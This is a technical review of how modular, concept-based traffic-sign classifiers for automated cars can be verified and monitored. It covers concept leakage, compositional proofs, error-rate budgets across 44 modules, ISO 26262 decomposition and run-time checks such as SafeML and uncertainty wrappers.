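A module's confidence may carry information beyond the concept the module is named after, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the module for the digit 0 outputs 0.98 on most 30 signs and 0.91 on most 80 signs. Both values mean that a 0 is present, but the exact value also indicates the speed limit. If developers train the last step on such values, it may learn to use the difference. The decision then depends partly on information that isn't in the interface specification, and an otherwise harmless update to the module could remove that information.

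*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ the module's output for it, *C*ⱼ the true value of a different concept, and *Y* the sign type.

- Inter-concept leakage: *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ)
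- Task leakage: *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

In the example, the output for the digit 0 has both. It contains more information about whether there is a 3, and about the sign type, than the presence of a 0 alone does.

Leakage is hard to measure. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as any accuracy beyond what perfect knowledge of the concepts would allow. That definition cannot reveal leakage on GTSRB, because perfect knowledge of the concepts is enough to identify every sign and no classifier could do better. A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and one has almost no measured leakage because it predicts the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts. Testing the modules one by one may also miss leakage, since *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) concludes that leakage damages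 the use of concepts far more than their detection.

### Whether separate training prevents it

Separate training removes one cause of leakage. When developers train the concept detectors and the last step together, the penalty for a wrong sign type also changes the detectors, which pushes information about the sign type into their outputs. Heidemann and colleagues trained their modules without that penalty. The nearest-centroid method also compares the outputs with fixed codes, so it can't learn to use small differences, such as that between 0.91 and 0.98. Rounding the outputs removes those differences, but with this method it lowered accuracy by 1.65 percentage points.

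None of this ensures that a module uses the feature it is named after. GTSRB has no labels for individual features, so each image is given the code of its class. Only stop signs are octagonal and only stop signs contain the word "stop", so the octagon and "stop" modules have identical labels, and the score of 99.996% does not show that the "stop" module recognizes the word. The module for the digit 3 has the same labels as a detector for 30 signs, because no other GTSRB sign contains a 3, so it has not been trained or tested on a 3 in any other sign, such as a 130 sign.

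Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher tested this with the digits 1 and 2, which often appear together in GTSRB (their correlation is 0.64). They trained one network to detect all the concepts, then edited the digits out of a picture. Removing the 1 hardly changed the output for either digit, but removing the 2 changed both. A network that infers a 1 from the presence of a 2 could read 20 as 120. The result comes from edited examples and varied a lot between training runs, so it suggests a risk but doesn't establish its size. For highly correlated concepts, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher suggest training one network per concept and giving more weight to images that contain only one of the pair, and they report promising first results.

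The most direct test of separate training appeared in November 2026, in *What You See Is What You Certify*. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) used photographs of signs from many countries and described each sign by its shape, border colour, background colour, symbol and text. They withheld 49 of the 244 resulting codes from training, although every feature in those codes also appeared on other signs. A system that detects the features themselves should be able to read these new combinations. The system they tested gave an answer only if its readings matched exactly one code in the table.

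| How the system read the features | New signs answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all features | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| A separate network for each feature group, each seeing the whole sign | 38.5% | 92.2% |
| Two networks, one seeing only the frame and one only the centre | 32.5% | 67.2% |
| The same two, with the view of the centre kept clear of the border | 40.4% | 46.7% |

On familiar signs, only about 1% of the answers were wrong, so an ordinary test would not have revealed any of this. Separate training alone made little difference. When the separate networks misread a symbol on a new sign, 67% of their wrong answers were symbols that occur in the same kind of frame on familiar signs, compared with 13% expected from random wrong answers, so they were using the surroundings to identify the symbol. Restricting each network's input helped much more. In the first version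 of the restricted design, the central window still included the slanted edges of triangular signs, and removing them cut the share of wrong answers by a further 20 percentage points.

A shortage of training pictures seems to explain some of the failures that leakage from the surroundings does not. With the frame and centre separated, the system misread 26% of the most common symbols on new signs, but more than two thirds of the rarer ones. A car whose training covers every sign it will meet would also have less trouble than this test suggests. Still, Heidemann and colleagues' modules all take the whole sign as input, like the separate networks that gave wrong answers 92% of the time. Good results on GTSRB therefore can't establish that the "digit 3" module detects the digit 3, which a specification or proof for that module would rely on.

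Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, because a real list of concepts is rarely complete and leaked information can fill the gaps. On bird photographs, classifiers with independently trained parts lost more accuracy than others when concepts were missing from the list. The argument is weaker for traffic signs, since their designers published the features that distinguish them. If the listed concepts can't tell two signs apart, engineers can add another concept, as with the Yield triangle, and its meaning is then documented.

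Developers can also search for faulty associations deliberately. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attach concept detectors to a trained network and look for tiny changes to a picture that make the network break a rule. For example, the network might still report a stop sign when its octagon detector no longer responds, breaking the rule that a stop sign must be octagonal. They found that retraining on such pictures corrected misleading associations better than retraining on ordinary attacks. For separate modules, a tester could draw artificial signs, such as an octagon without the word "stop", and check whether each module responds only to its own feature.

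### What the modules cost

**Accuracy.** The modular classifier is 97.83% accurate on GTSRB, while the best undivided networks reach 99.9%, so it makes about twenty times as many errors. Part of the gap may come from using an older type of network, but Heidemann and colleagues didn't train an undivided ResNet-18 for comparison. Costa de Araujo and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the same type of network in both designs and 50 training runs. The undivided version averaged 99.06% and the version with concepts 97.34%, which is nearly three times as many errors. The version with concepts also found about two percentage points fewer of the roadwork signs on average, which their system must not miss, although the best concept classifier missed only one.

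Heidemann and colleagues don't break down their finished classifier's errors, so we don't know whether it makes more or fewer of the dangerous ones. The table also doesn't seem to help with familiar signs. Ngo and colleagues tested this on artificial birds made of interchangeable parts and found no gain in accuracy or robustness over an undivided network trained equally well.

**Computation.** A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 44 of them have nearly 500 million and need 44 times the computation of one. A car's computer can run them in parallel, but must do so for every sign in every frame. Sharing networks between features reduces the computation. In the bird experiments, a design with five small networks and a locator for the parts needed at most 2.4 times the computation of a single ResNet-18. A version in which one network read all five parts in turn was wrong in 0.9% of its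 answers, compared with 0.5% for separate networks. But if features share a network, developers can't update one feature without re-checking the others.

Labelling GTSRB by concept requires filling in a table of 43 classes by 44 concepts once, after which each image gets the labels of its class. This is quick but inaccurate for individual images. If a branch covers the 3 on a 30 sign, the image is still labelled as containing a 3, which trains the module to guess. In Ngo and colleagues' bird experiments, separate networks given the whole picture gave wrong answers 33% of the time on new combinations. Labelling only visible parts, and checking that the part was in view, reduced this to 5.6%. Labelling visibility in 52,000 sign images would take much more work than filling in the table.

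The table can also contain errors. Ngo and colleagues drafted theirs for 400 kinds of sign from the signs' names, then compared it with photographs and corrected 728 of its 2,000 entries. Many of the mistakes arose because they had assumed European shapes and colours for signs in the Americas and Australia. When they deliberately put errors into 5% of the bird table, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.5% to 4.4%, though the networks had not changed.

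**Signs with the same code.** A list of features that distinguishes 43 signs may not distinguish a larger set. Under Heidemann and colleagues' scheme, the German 10 and 100 km/h signs would have the same code, as would a 110 sign from another country, because all three contain only the digits 0 and 1. In Ngo and colleagues' worldwide collection, 286 kinds of sign produced 244 codes, partly because the table treats different drawings of a symbol as the same. Of those codes, 218 differ from some other code in a single feature group, so one misread symbol or number can produce the code of a different valid sign.

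Industry has taken up the idea without publishing comparable tests. FEV has applied for a patent on its feature-based design. Fraunhofer IKS also offers modular concepts for factory inspection, and its *DEEP Series, Part 3* describes reusing a module for one kind of moulding defect across different plastic parts. According to the institute's general page on the method, *Concept-based Models*, one problem still to be solved before safety-critical use is proving that a concept output represents the named concept.

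## Combining evidence about parts into a claim about the whole

A developer who splits a sign classifier into modules has separate evidence about each module, but the safety case must include a claim about the sign that the whole classifier reports. A simple logical rule combines proofs about the modules, but the result of combining measured error rates depends heavily on whether the modules fail together.

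### The assume-guarantee rule

Proving a network correct in parts, as Kern and Teuber suggest, is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. For two consecutive parts, the rule is:

- Part 1 turns every input that satisfies A into values that satisfy I.
- Part 2 turns all values that satisfy I into an output that satisfies G.
- Therefore, the whole turns every input that satisfies A into an output that satisfies G.

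For a sign classifier, condition A might be that the input is a picture very close to one particular photograph of a 30 sign. Condition I might be that the outputs for the sign's features are above 0.9 and all other outputs are below 0.1, and condition G that the classifier reports 30. Concept modules work side by side, so each would need a separate proof for its share of I. Part 2 would be the table that turns features into a sign type.

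The hard part is finding an I that part 1 can guarantee and part 2 can rely on. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. Part 1 computes

*h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂,

and part 2 computes *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. An engineer wants to prove that *y* is at least 0.1.

This is true because *x*₁ cancels out and *y* equals 2*x*₂, which is never below 0.2. But the proof fails if the interface records only a range for each value, with *h*₁ between 0.5 and 0.8 and *h*₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, because the lowest *y* these ranges permit is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

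The ranges permit combinations that never occur. *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't both be 0.5, because *h*₁ is 0.5 only when *x*₁ is 0.4, and *h*₂ is 0.5 only when *x*₁ is 0.6. Both ranges are already exact and can't be tightened, so the interface also has to record how the two values are related, for example that *h*₁ − *h*₂ is at least 0.2. This bound can be proved from part 1 and its inputs, and it directly implies the result for *y*. In a real network, a thousand values may cross the cut, which makes almost 500,000 pairs that might be related.

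### Cutting a network into consecutive parts

The tool CoVeNN applies the rule automatically. Duong, Shriver and colleagues built it because existing verifiers run out of memory (*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, 2025). α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT store their bounds in graphics card memory, and with 24 GB, both failed on networks with more than nine blocks of three convolutional layers.

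CoVeNN runs one of these verifiers on smaller pieces:

1. It cuts the network between layers, preferably late in the network and where few values cross, and makes the pieces as large as the verifier can handle.
2. It computes a range for each value at the cut that is certain to be valid but usually too wide. If the verifier can prove the last part from these ranges, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, it searches for the lowest and highest values that permitted inputs produce. This range is narrower, but the search may have missed some inputs.
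4. It picks a range between the two and asks the verifier to prove it for the earlier part.
5. If that fails, it widens the range to what the verifier could prove and tries the last part again, for up to four rounds.

In Duong and colleagues' example, one value was guaranteed to lie between −10 and 10, while the search found only values from −4 to 4. CoVeNN tried the range −5 to 5. The verifier could prove only −7 to 7, but that was narrow enough to complete the proof.

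The experiments covered seven networks with 20 properties each, 140 in all. The ResNets classify small photographs, and the VAEs compress images and reconstruct them. The table shows how many properties each method proved, with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, steps 1 and 2 only | Full CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, basic | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
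| VAE, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as NeuralSAT alone. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, the total rose from 11 to 59. CoVeNN cut the largest network, which has more than a million neurons, into three parts.

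Most of CoVeNN's gain came from networks that didn't fit in memory. On ResNet6, which CoVeNN didn't split, it proved the same 11 properties as NeuralSAT. A graphics card with more memory would probably narrow the gap. For 42 of the 140 properties, no tool found a proof, and Duong and colleagues don't know whether those properties are true. CoVeNN can't show that a property is false, because it only answers "proved" or "unknown".

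Like the proofs for an undivided classifier, these proofs and the ranges at the cut each cover only one image's neighbourhood. A person can't interpret those ranges or write them into a specification. Because CoVeNN's interface consists only of ranges, CoVeNN could not prove the bound on *y* in the small example if it cut the network at *h*₁ and *h*₂, however many rounds it ran.

### Assuming what nobody can prove

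If engineers can't prove I for part 1, they can assume it and check it while the car drives. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) for an Audi network that takes a camera picture and outputs the next point to steer towards. Among other properties, they wanted the network never to suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

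No formula over pixels describes a road that bends right. They therefore trained a small extra network to recognise right bends from the values in a late layer, and verified only the layers after it. For I, they recorded the range of each value in that layer over the training pictures. Ranges alone were often too loose, for the same reason as in the example with *h*₁ and *h*₂, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring values.

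With this I, they could prove some properties, including the one about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight on in a right bend, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. The successful proofs hold only for pictures that produce values inside the recorded ranges, so the car has to check every new picture and disregard the proof when a value falls outside them.

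The extra network makes mistakes too. If γ is the probability that a picture shows a right bend and the extra network misses it, the claim holds with a probability of only 1 − γ. This is a serious problem for traffic signs, because a proof that the classifier never reads a 30 sign as 80 would need an extra network that recognises 30 signs, which is the classifier's own task. There is little reason to expect γ to be much smaller than the error rate the proof is meant to rule out.

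### Perception and controller

Engineers can also put the whole network in one part and everything that acts on its output in the other. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. They divide this claim into two contracts:

- **Controller and vehicle:** if the network reports red, the car stops within three seconds.
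- **Network:** if the light is red, the network reports red.

Existing verification tools can handle the controller's contract. One method for the network's contract groups training images that are close together and have the same label, then uses a verifier to prove that the network gives that label throughout the region around each group. With this method, the claim about the whole car holds only for images in those regions, so the car needs a safe response to all others.

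They had proved results about 177 such regions for a network that helps drones avoid collisions. That network takes five numbers as input, whereas a small picture of a sign has 3,072. In 52 of the 177 regions, the proof excluded only particular wrong answers. A proof of that kind could be enough for a network that reads signs, since engineers may accept that it sometimes reads 30 as 20 as long as it never reads 30 as 80.

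Păsăreanu later reversed the procedure and asked what the controller needs from the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Each estimate has three levels, so there are nine possible readings.

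They first checked that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if every reading is correct. Then they allowed the readings to be anything, and worked backwards from each accident to find the sequences of readings that lead to it. Removing only those sequences leaves the weakest assumption about the readings that still keeps the aircraft safe. The model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, but the assumption has only seven. With 303 possible readings instead of nine, the calculation still took less than a minute and a half.

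The assumption permits many wrong readings. If the aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing further right, three of the nine readings are safe, because all three make the controller turn left. The same analysis would help with speed limits. A driverless taxi that can't go faster than 60 km/h would behave the same way after a sign for 60, 70, 80, 100 or 120, so 20 of the 56 possible confusions among GTSRB's speed limits wouldn't affect its speed.

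The aircraft's true position is unknown during taxiing, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived an assumption that refers only to the readings. A monitor can check this assumption as the aircraft taxis and abort when the readings violate it. In their model, an aircraft with this monitor never leaves the taxiway. But the monitor is almost certain to abort if the run is long enough. This takes longer with a more accurate network.

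This kind of monitor would not work for speed limits. The aircraft starts from a known position and its movements follow from its commands, so the monitor can rule out dangerous sequences without observing the taxiway. A car's movements don't determine the limit on the next sign. If the true limit could be 30, a reading of 80 is never safe to accept by itself, so the weakest assumption would accept only the lowest limit on every road. A useful check needs a second source of information, such as the map.

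Proofs about the network and the controller usually come from different tools, so both must use exactly the same I. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses this with a language called Vehicle. Engineers write the network's specification once, and Vehicle translates it for both the network verifier and the program that checks the whole-system proof.

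Researchers often leave assumptions about perception unstated. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, while 54% concerned the mathematical model. A proof that a car brakes correctly may therefore depend on an unstated assumption that the sign reader is perfect.

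### Replacing certainty with probability

A network that is right 99% of the time doesn't satisfy a contract that says "always", so engineers need a version of the rule for error rates. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, prove one for consecutive stretches of operation. If the probability of failure is at most ε in the first stretch and at most ε′ in the second, the probability over both is at most

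1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).

The two failures don't have to be independent, but the bound ε′ must hold for every state the system can be in after the first stretch.

They applied this to TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They assumed that the aircraft very likely starts straight on the centre line, and calculated the worst-case probability that it strays too far from the line over two stretches of 20 steps each.

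| Light | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Based on bright and dark images pooled together | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark. A sign module's error rate has the same weakness if it averages over clear and foggy pictures.

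### Error rates for 44 modules

Heidemann and colleagues' sign classifier has 44 concept modules. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of images, independently of the others. The probability that all 44 are right is

0.99⁴⁴ = 0.64,

so more than a third of images have at least one wrong feature.

Real modules can do better. Costa de Araujo and colleagues' classifier got at least one concept wrong on only 342 of 12,630 test images, or 2.7%. Most symbols are absent from most signs, so a detector for a rare symbol is usually right when it reports nothing. When several errors fall on the same image, they also leave more of the other images free of errors.

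To guarantee a low error rate without assuming independence, engineers can add up the modules' error rates. The probability that at least one module is wrong is never greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. If the classifier may misread 1 sign in 10,000, each of the 44 modules may be wrong on at most

0.0001 / 44 = 0.0000023,

or about 2.3 signs in a million. By the 3/*n* rule for error-free tests, showing this takes about 1.3 million signs per module, compared with 30,000 for the whole classifier. At the 240 signs an hour that Stallkamp and colleagues recorded, that is 5,500 hours of driving instead of 125.

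Each test gives 95% confidence in only one module's bound, so some of the 44 bounds could easily be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all of them at once, testers need each module to process about 3 million signs without an error.

Testers can avoid this by running all the modules on the same signs and counting the signs on which any module is wrong. If they find none among 30,000, the error rate for the whole set is below 1 in 10,000, and no addition is needed. The much larger number comes from testing each module separately.

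This weakens one argument for splitting the classifier, that developers need to re-check only the module they have changed. If they replace the module for the digit 3, testing it alone to the required 2.3 errors in a million takes 1.3 million signs, while testing the whole classifier again takes 30,000 new ones. Separate tests are still useful for finding faults and for rejecting a bad module early, but they need a very large number of signs to show a very low error rate.

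### Larger datasets and error-tolerant codes

Developers can test a module on any dataset that shows its feature, which makes a large test more feasible, but most still cannot obtain 1.3 million different signs. Even the worldwide collection TS-1M has only about 975,000 original images. Testers also need signs that contain a 3 to measure how often the module for that digit misses it.

Developers can also set looser limits for modules whose errors do little harm, such as one that only distinguishes pedestrians from children crossing. But if 22 of the 44 modules can contribute to dangerous errors, each of those 22 must still process 660,000 signs without an error.

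Codes that tolerate errors help much more. If the codes of any two signs differ in at least three features, the classifier can fail only when two or more modules are wrong. There are 946 pairs among 44 modules, so if each module is wrong with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the probability of failure is at most

946 × *p*².

This stays below 1 in 10,000 if *p* is no more than about 1 in 3,100. Showing that *p* is this low requires testing each module on about 9,200 signs without an error, less than 1% of the 1.3 million.

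Heidemann and colleagues' codes don't meet this condition, because the codes for 20 and 120 differ only in the digit 1. Developers would have to add features until every dangerous pair is far enough apart. The calculation also assumes independence.

### Why blur makes modules fail together

The codes for 30 and 80 differ in two features, the digit 3 and the digit 8. If the classifier rounds the modules' outputs, it reads 30 as 80 only when one module misses the 3 and the other falsely detects an 8. If each error has a probability of 1% and the two are independent, both occur on 1 sign in 10,000, so two mediocre modules would seem to meet a strict requirement.

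But a 3 looks much like an 8 with the left side open. Blur can close the gaps, so the same blurred picture can be both hard to recognize as a 3 and easy to mistake for an 8.

Suppose 2% of pictures are blurred, and each module is wrong on 45% of the blurred pictures and 0.1% of the clear ones. Each module's overall error rate is still about 1%. Even if the modules' errors are independent among blurred pictures, both modules are wrong on 0.02 × 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.4% of all pictures. That is 1 sign in 250, forty times the rate calculated by assuming that errors are independent across all pictures.

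Fog, glare, dirt on the lens and a badly placed bounding box can also affect many modules at once. If such conditions cause two or more modules to fail on 1 sign in 1,000, the classifier may fail ten times more often than a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, however accurate each module is on clear pictures. To show that joint failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, testers have to run all the modules together on 30,000 signs without a joint failure. Testing the whole classifier directly takes just as many signs, so error-tolerant codes may lower the error rate but don't reduce the evidence needed to show that it is low enough.

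Testers can measure how much errors coincide instead of assuming they are independent. Nagao (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, proposes two such measures for systems that combine several object detectors, and uses them in a driving simulator to choose detectors whose errors complement each other. For programs that vote on an answer, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses the ratio of the improvement voting achieves to the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

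For the ten-image vote that Groß and colleagues tested on traffic signs, this ratio is a little over a half, yet the vote was wrong at least 60 times as often as it would have been if its errors had been independent.

### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 has a rule for dividing a requirement between parts. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes it as breaking a safety requirement into redundant ones, each of which achieves the safety goal by itself. Engineers may then develop the parts to lower integrity levels, for example by replacing one requirement at level D with two at level B. If the parts are not sufficiently independent, both keep the original level.

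Most concept modules don't qualify for a lower safety level because they are not redundant. The module for a red border can't distinguish 30 from 80, so it can't prevent a misreading if the digit modules fail. If a classifier that has to meet level D is split into 44 modules, each module normally has to meet level D too.

A stop sign is a more promising case because either the octagon or the word "stop" is enough to identify it, so a car could stop when either module responds. But both modules receive the same camera image, and snow can cover the outline and the word together. In GTSRB the two modules also have identical training labels, so both may have learned to respond to the same feature.

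Engineers look for such connections in a dependent failure analysis. According to Embitel's *How important is dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262*, engineers must consider both cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another's, and common-cause failures, in which a single event makes several parts fail, to establish independence. If a detector cuts off half the sign, the failure cascades through all the later modules. A damaged camera or a wrong label in shared training data is a common cause.

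This analysis covers only malfunctions, because ISO excludes nominal performance from this part of the standard too. Two modules that run on separate chips with separate power supplies could therefore pass the analysis and still both misread the same blurred 3. An advance notice of the 2019 paper, *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019), proposes extending the analysis to the technological shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers. Engineers assessing a sign reader would then have to consider fog, glare and blur as common causes, alongside a failed power supply.

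Errors from a camera and a map are closer to independent than errors from two modules that share a picture, since fog doesn't change the map. But the camera and map can still fail together, for example at new roadworks, where mud may cover the temporary 30 sign while the map still shows the old limit of 80. And if the map's supplier collected the limits with the same kind of camera and classifier, a sign that is hard to read could cause the same error in both.

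## Catching errors while the car is driving

Even a classifier that did well in tests will misread some signs on the road. Engineers therefore add run-time monitors, which check each reading while the car is driving and can reject it before the car acts on it. A reading can pass through as many as seven checks, in roughly this order.

| Guard | Catches | Misses | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
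| Image quality | Dirty lens, heavy blur, tiny boxes | Sharp pictures of the wrong thing | Waits for a better frame |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Advertisements, scenery, new conditions | One familiar sign read as another | Discards the reading or enters a fallback mode |
| Uncertainty estimate | Readings made in conditions where errors are common | Errors in apparently good conditions | Waits, or keeps to the lower limit |
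| Several networks | Errors that only one network makes | Errors the networks share | Outvotes the odd one, or rejects |
| Agreement over frames | Brief misreadings | Errors that last for the whole approach | Keeps the previous limit until readings agree |
| Map | Large misreadings, signs for other roads | Errors that the map shares | Looks for more evidence |
| List of valid limits | Limits that don't exist in the country | Wrong limits that do exist | Discards the reading |

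### Poor images

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes Edge-TSR, a sign reader built for a small in-car computer. It discards any detection box below a minimum size, because the picture inside has too little detail to tell similar signs apart. Other checks look for evidence of a failing camera, such as dead pixels, a broken lens or extreme brightness. Developers can train a small network to detect these problems by artificially damaging good pictures.

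If one frame fails the check, the car can wait for the next, but if every frame fails, the system has to switch itself off and tell the driver. The system can also be unavailable when the camera has no fault. Kia warns that its speed limit assist may not operate for 15 seconds after the camera starts or restarts, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 metres in that time.

### Inputs unlike the training data

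The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to reject any image for which the classifier's highest softmax output is low. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) compared this method with several other detectors. They mixed GTSRB signs with pictures the classifier had not been trained to recognise, including rooms, landscapes, wildlife and random noise.

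The system also includes a rule check. Two further networks identify the object's colour and shape, which must match the combination required for each sign. If the classifier identifies a stop sign but the other networks identify a blue circle, the reading breaks a rule. Each broken rule changes the outlier score by a weight learned from the training data, so an engineer can see why the system rejected an image.

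The table shows how many real signs each detector wrongly rejected when set to catch 95% of the other pictures.

| Detector | Separate networks | Networks that share their early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Rules alone | 94% | 100% |
| Ensemble with rules | 0.5% | 3.7% |

The highest softmax output alone wrongly rejected 3.0%.

The rules alone are poor at detecting pictures that aren't signs, because many such pictures satisfy them. A random non-sign picture got a higher outlier score than a random sign 86% of the time, counting ties as half. If real signs almost never break a rule, the rules must catch about 72% of non-sign pictures, since 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86. To catch 95% of them, the detector must also reject pictures that break no rule, which include nearly all the real signs.

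When the networks shared their early layers, the 86% fell to 54%, little better than chance, and adding the rules made the ensemble slightly worse. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had expected this, because networks that share layers tend to make mistakes together. This is a good argument for training modules separately, because a colour module can only expose the classifier's mistakes if it doesn't repeat them.

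A room or a landscape is easy to tell apart from a traffic sign, though. Mishra and colleagues filmed signs that were missing from their reader's 41 classes or had unusual shapes or lettering. The reader's accuracy on these signs was 37%, compared with 75% on busy city streets, and its main failure was to misclassify unknown signs with high confidence. The colour and shape rules also can't catch the most dangerous confusion between familiar signs, which is between 30 and 80, because both signs are round with a red border.

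### SafeML and the platoon

SafeML, which researchers at the University of Hull and their partners introduced in 2020, measures the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data. One of its measures is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount that values must shift to turn one set into the other. If three training pixels have brightness 100, 120 and 140 and three recent ones have 60, 80 and 100, the distance is 40. When the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the system stops relying on the classifier.

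Developers have to choose that threshold and the number of inputs to collect. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculated how many samples a statistical test needs to tell two distributions apart. For data from a driving simulator, it needed 91, which they raised to 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames a second. They took their first threshold from the distances of misclassified data, then raised it in small steps to reduce false alarms.

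They also tested SafeML on GTSRB, using values from the classifier's last layer instead of raw pixels. SafeML completely separated correct readings from wrong ones, but most of the wrong readings came from one sign class that they had deliberately left out of the classifier's scope.

A car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in four seconds, which is most of its approach to a sign. A batch of recent frames is therefore better for detecting a lasting change, such as fog or entry into a foreign country, than for catching a single misreading.

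Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied SafeML to single images instead. They simulated a platoon of automated vehicles following a human-driven one at a set distance, and used a network trained on GTSRB to read the speed limits. SafeML measures how much each image's red, green and blue values differ from those of training images in the class the network chose. For each colour, it estimates the probability of a difference that large arising by chance, and it flags the image if any of these probabilities is 1% or less.

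The flag goes to a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The network combines the flag with the speed limit the classifier read, the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensor data. It uses these to calculate the probabilities of six states, ranging from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the "critical ML failure" state, the vehicle falls back to a basic form of adaptive cruise control.

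In one case, the classifier read a 30 sign as 60 while the vehicle was travelling at 40. Without SafeML, the most probable state in such a case is "fully safe", at 42%, because the vehicle appears to be below the limit. With SafeML's flag, the probability of "fully safe" fell to 2% and the probability of the failure state rose to 54%.

Every flagged image got the same 54% if the vehicle was below the limit the classifier had read, and 42% if it was above. SafeML passes on only a yes or a no, so these figures come from the probabilities already stored in the Bayesian network. They don't depend on how unusual the image is or measure how badly the classifier was doing. If SafeML passed on the distance it measures, the vehicle could respond more gradually.

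The study also doesn't establish how often SafeML is right. Two of the eight flagged images in its main comparison were false alarms, because the classifier had read them correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also report occasional misses, but give no rate for either kind of error. False alarms could be common, because a single picture usually has a narrower range of brightness than a whole class of training pictures.

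### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, build uncertainty wrappers, which estimate how reliable a classifier's output is without using its internal workings. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) defines uncertainty as the probability that the output is wrong. A dependable estimate is a justified upper bound on that probability, at a stated level of confidence. One part of the wrapper checks, for instance by GPS, whether the car is inside the area developers built the network for. Another estimates the effect of conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.

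The second part is a decision tree that sorts images into groups with similar error rates. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration images in each group and calculated an upper bound on each group's error rate at 99.9% confidence. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's bound. Even a group with no errors gets a bound above zero. By the formula for error-free tests, the bound is 3.4% with 200 images, and lowering it to 0.72% takes about 960 images.

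They then extended the wrapper to a series of images of the same sign, choosing the class by majority vote. The wrapper now also uses the number of readings so far, the share that agree with the vote, the number of different classes that have appeared, and how certain the agreeing readings were. They compared the extended wrapper with simpler ways of estimating the vote's uncertainty.

| Estimate of uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
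|---|---|---|
| Single image, no vote | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, with the latest image's uncertainty | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Vote, with all the uncertainties multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, with the highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, with the lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Vote, with the extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct reading. A lower score is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from understating the probability of an error.

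Multiplying the uncertainties of successive readings is correct only if their errors are independent, and errors in successive frames are not. Three readings with an uncertainty of 8% each would give a combined uncertainty of 0.05%, which is far too low. Multiplying still has the third-best Brier score, so a developer who looked only at Brier scores could choose a dangerous method.

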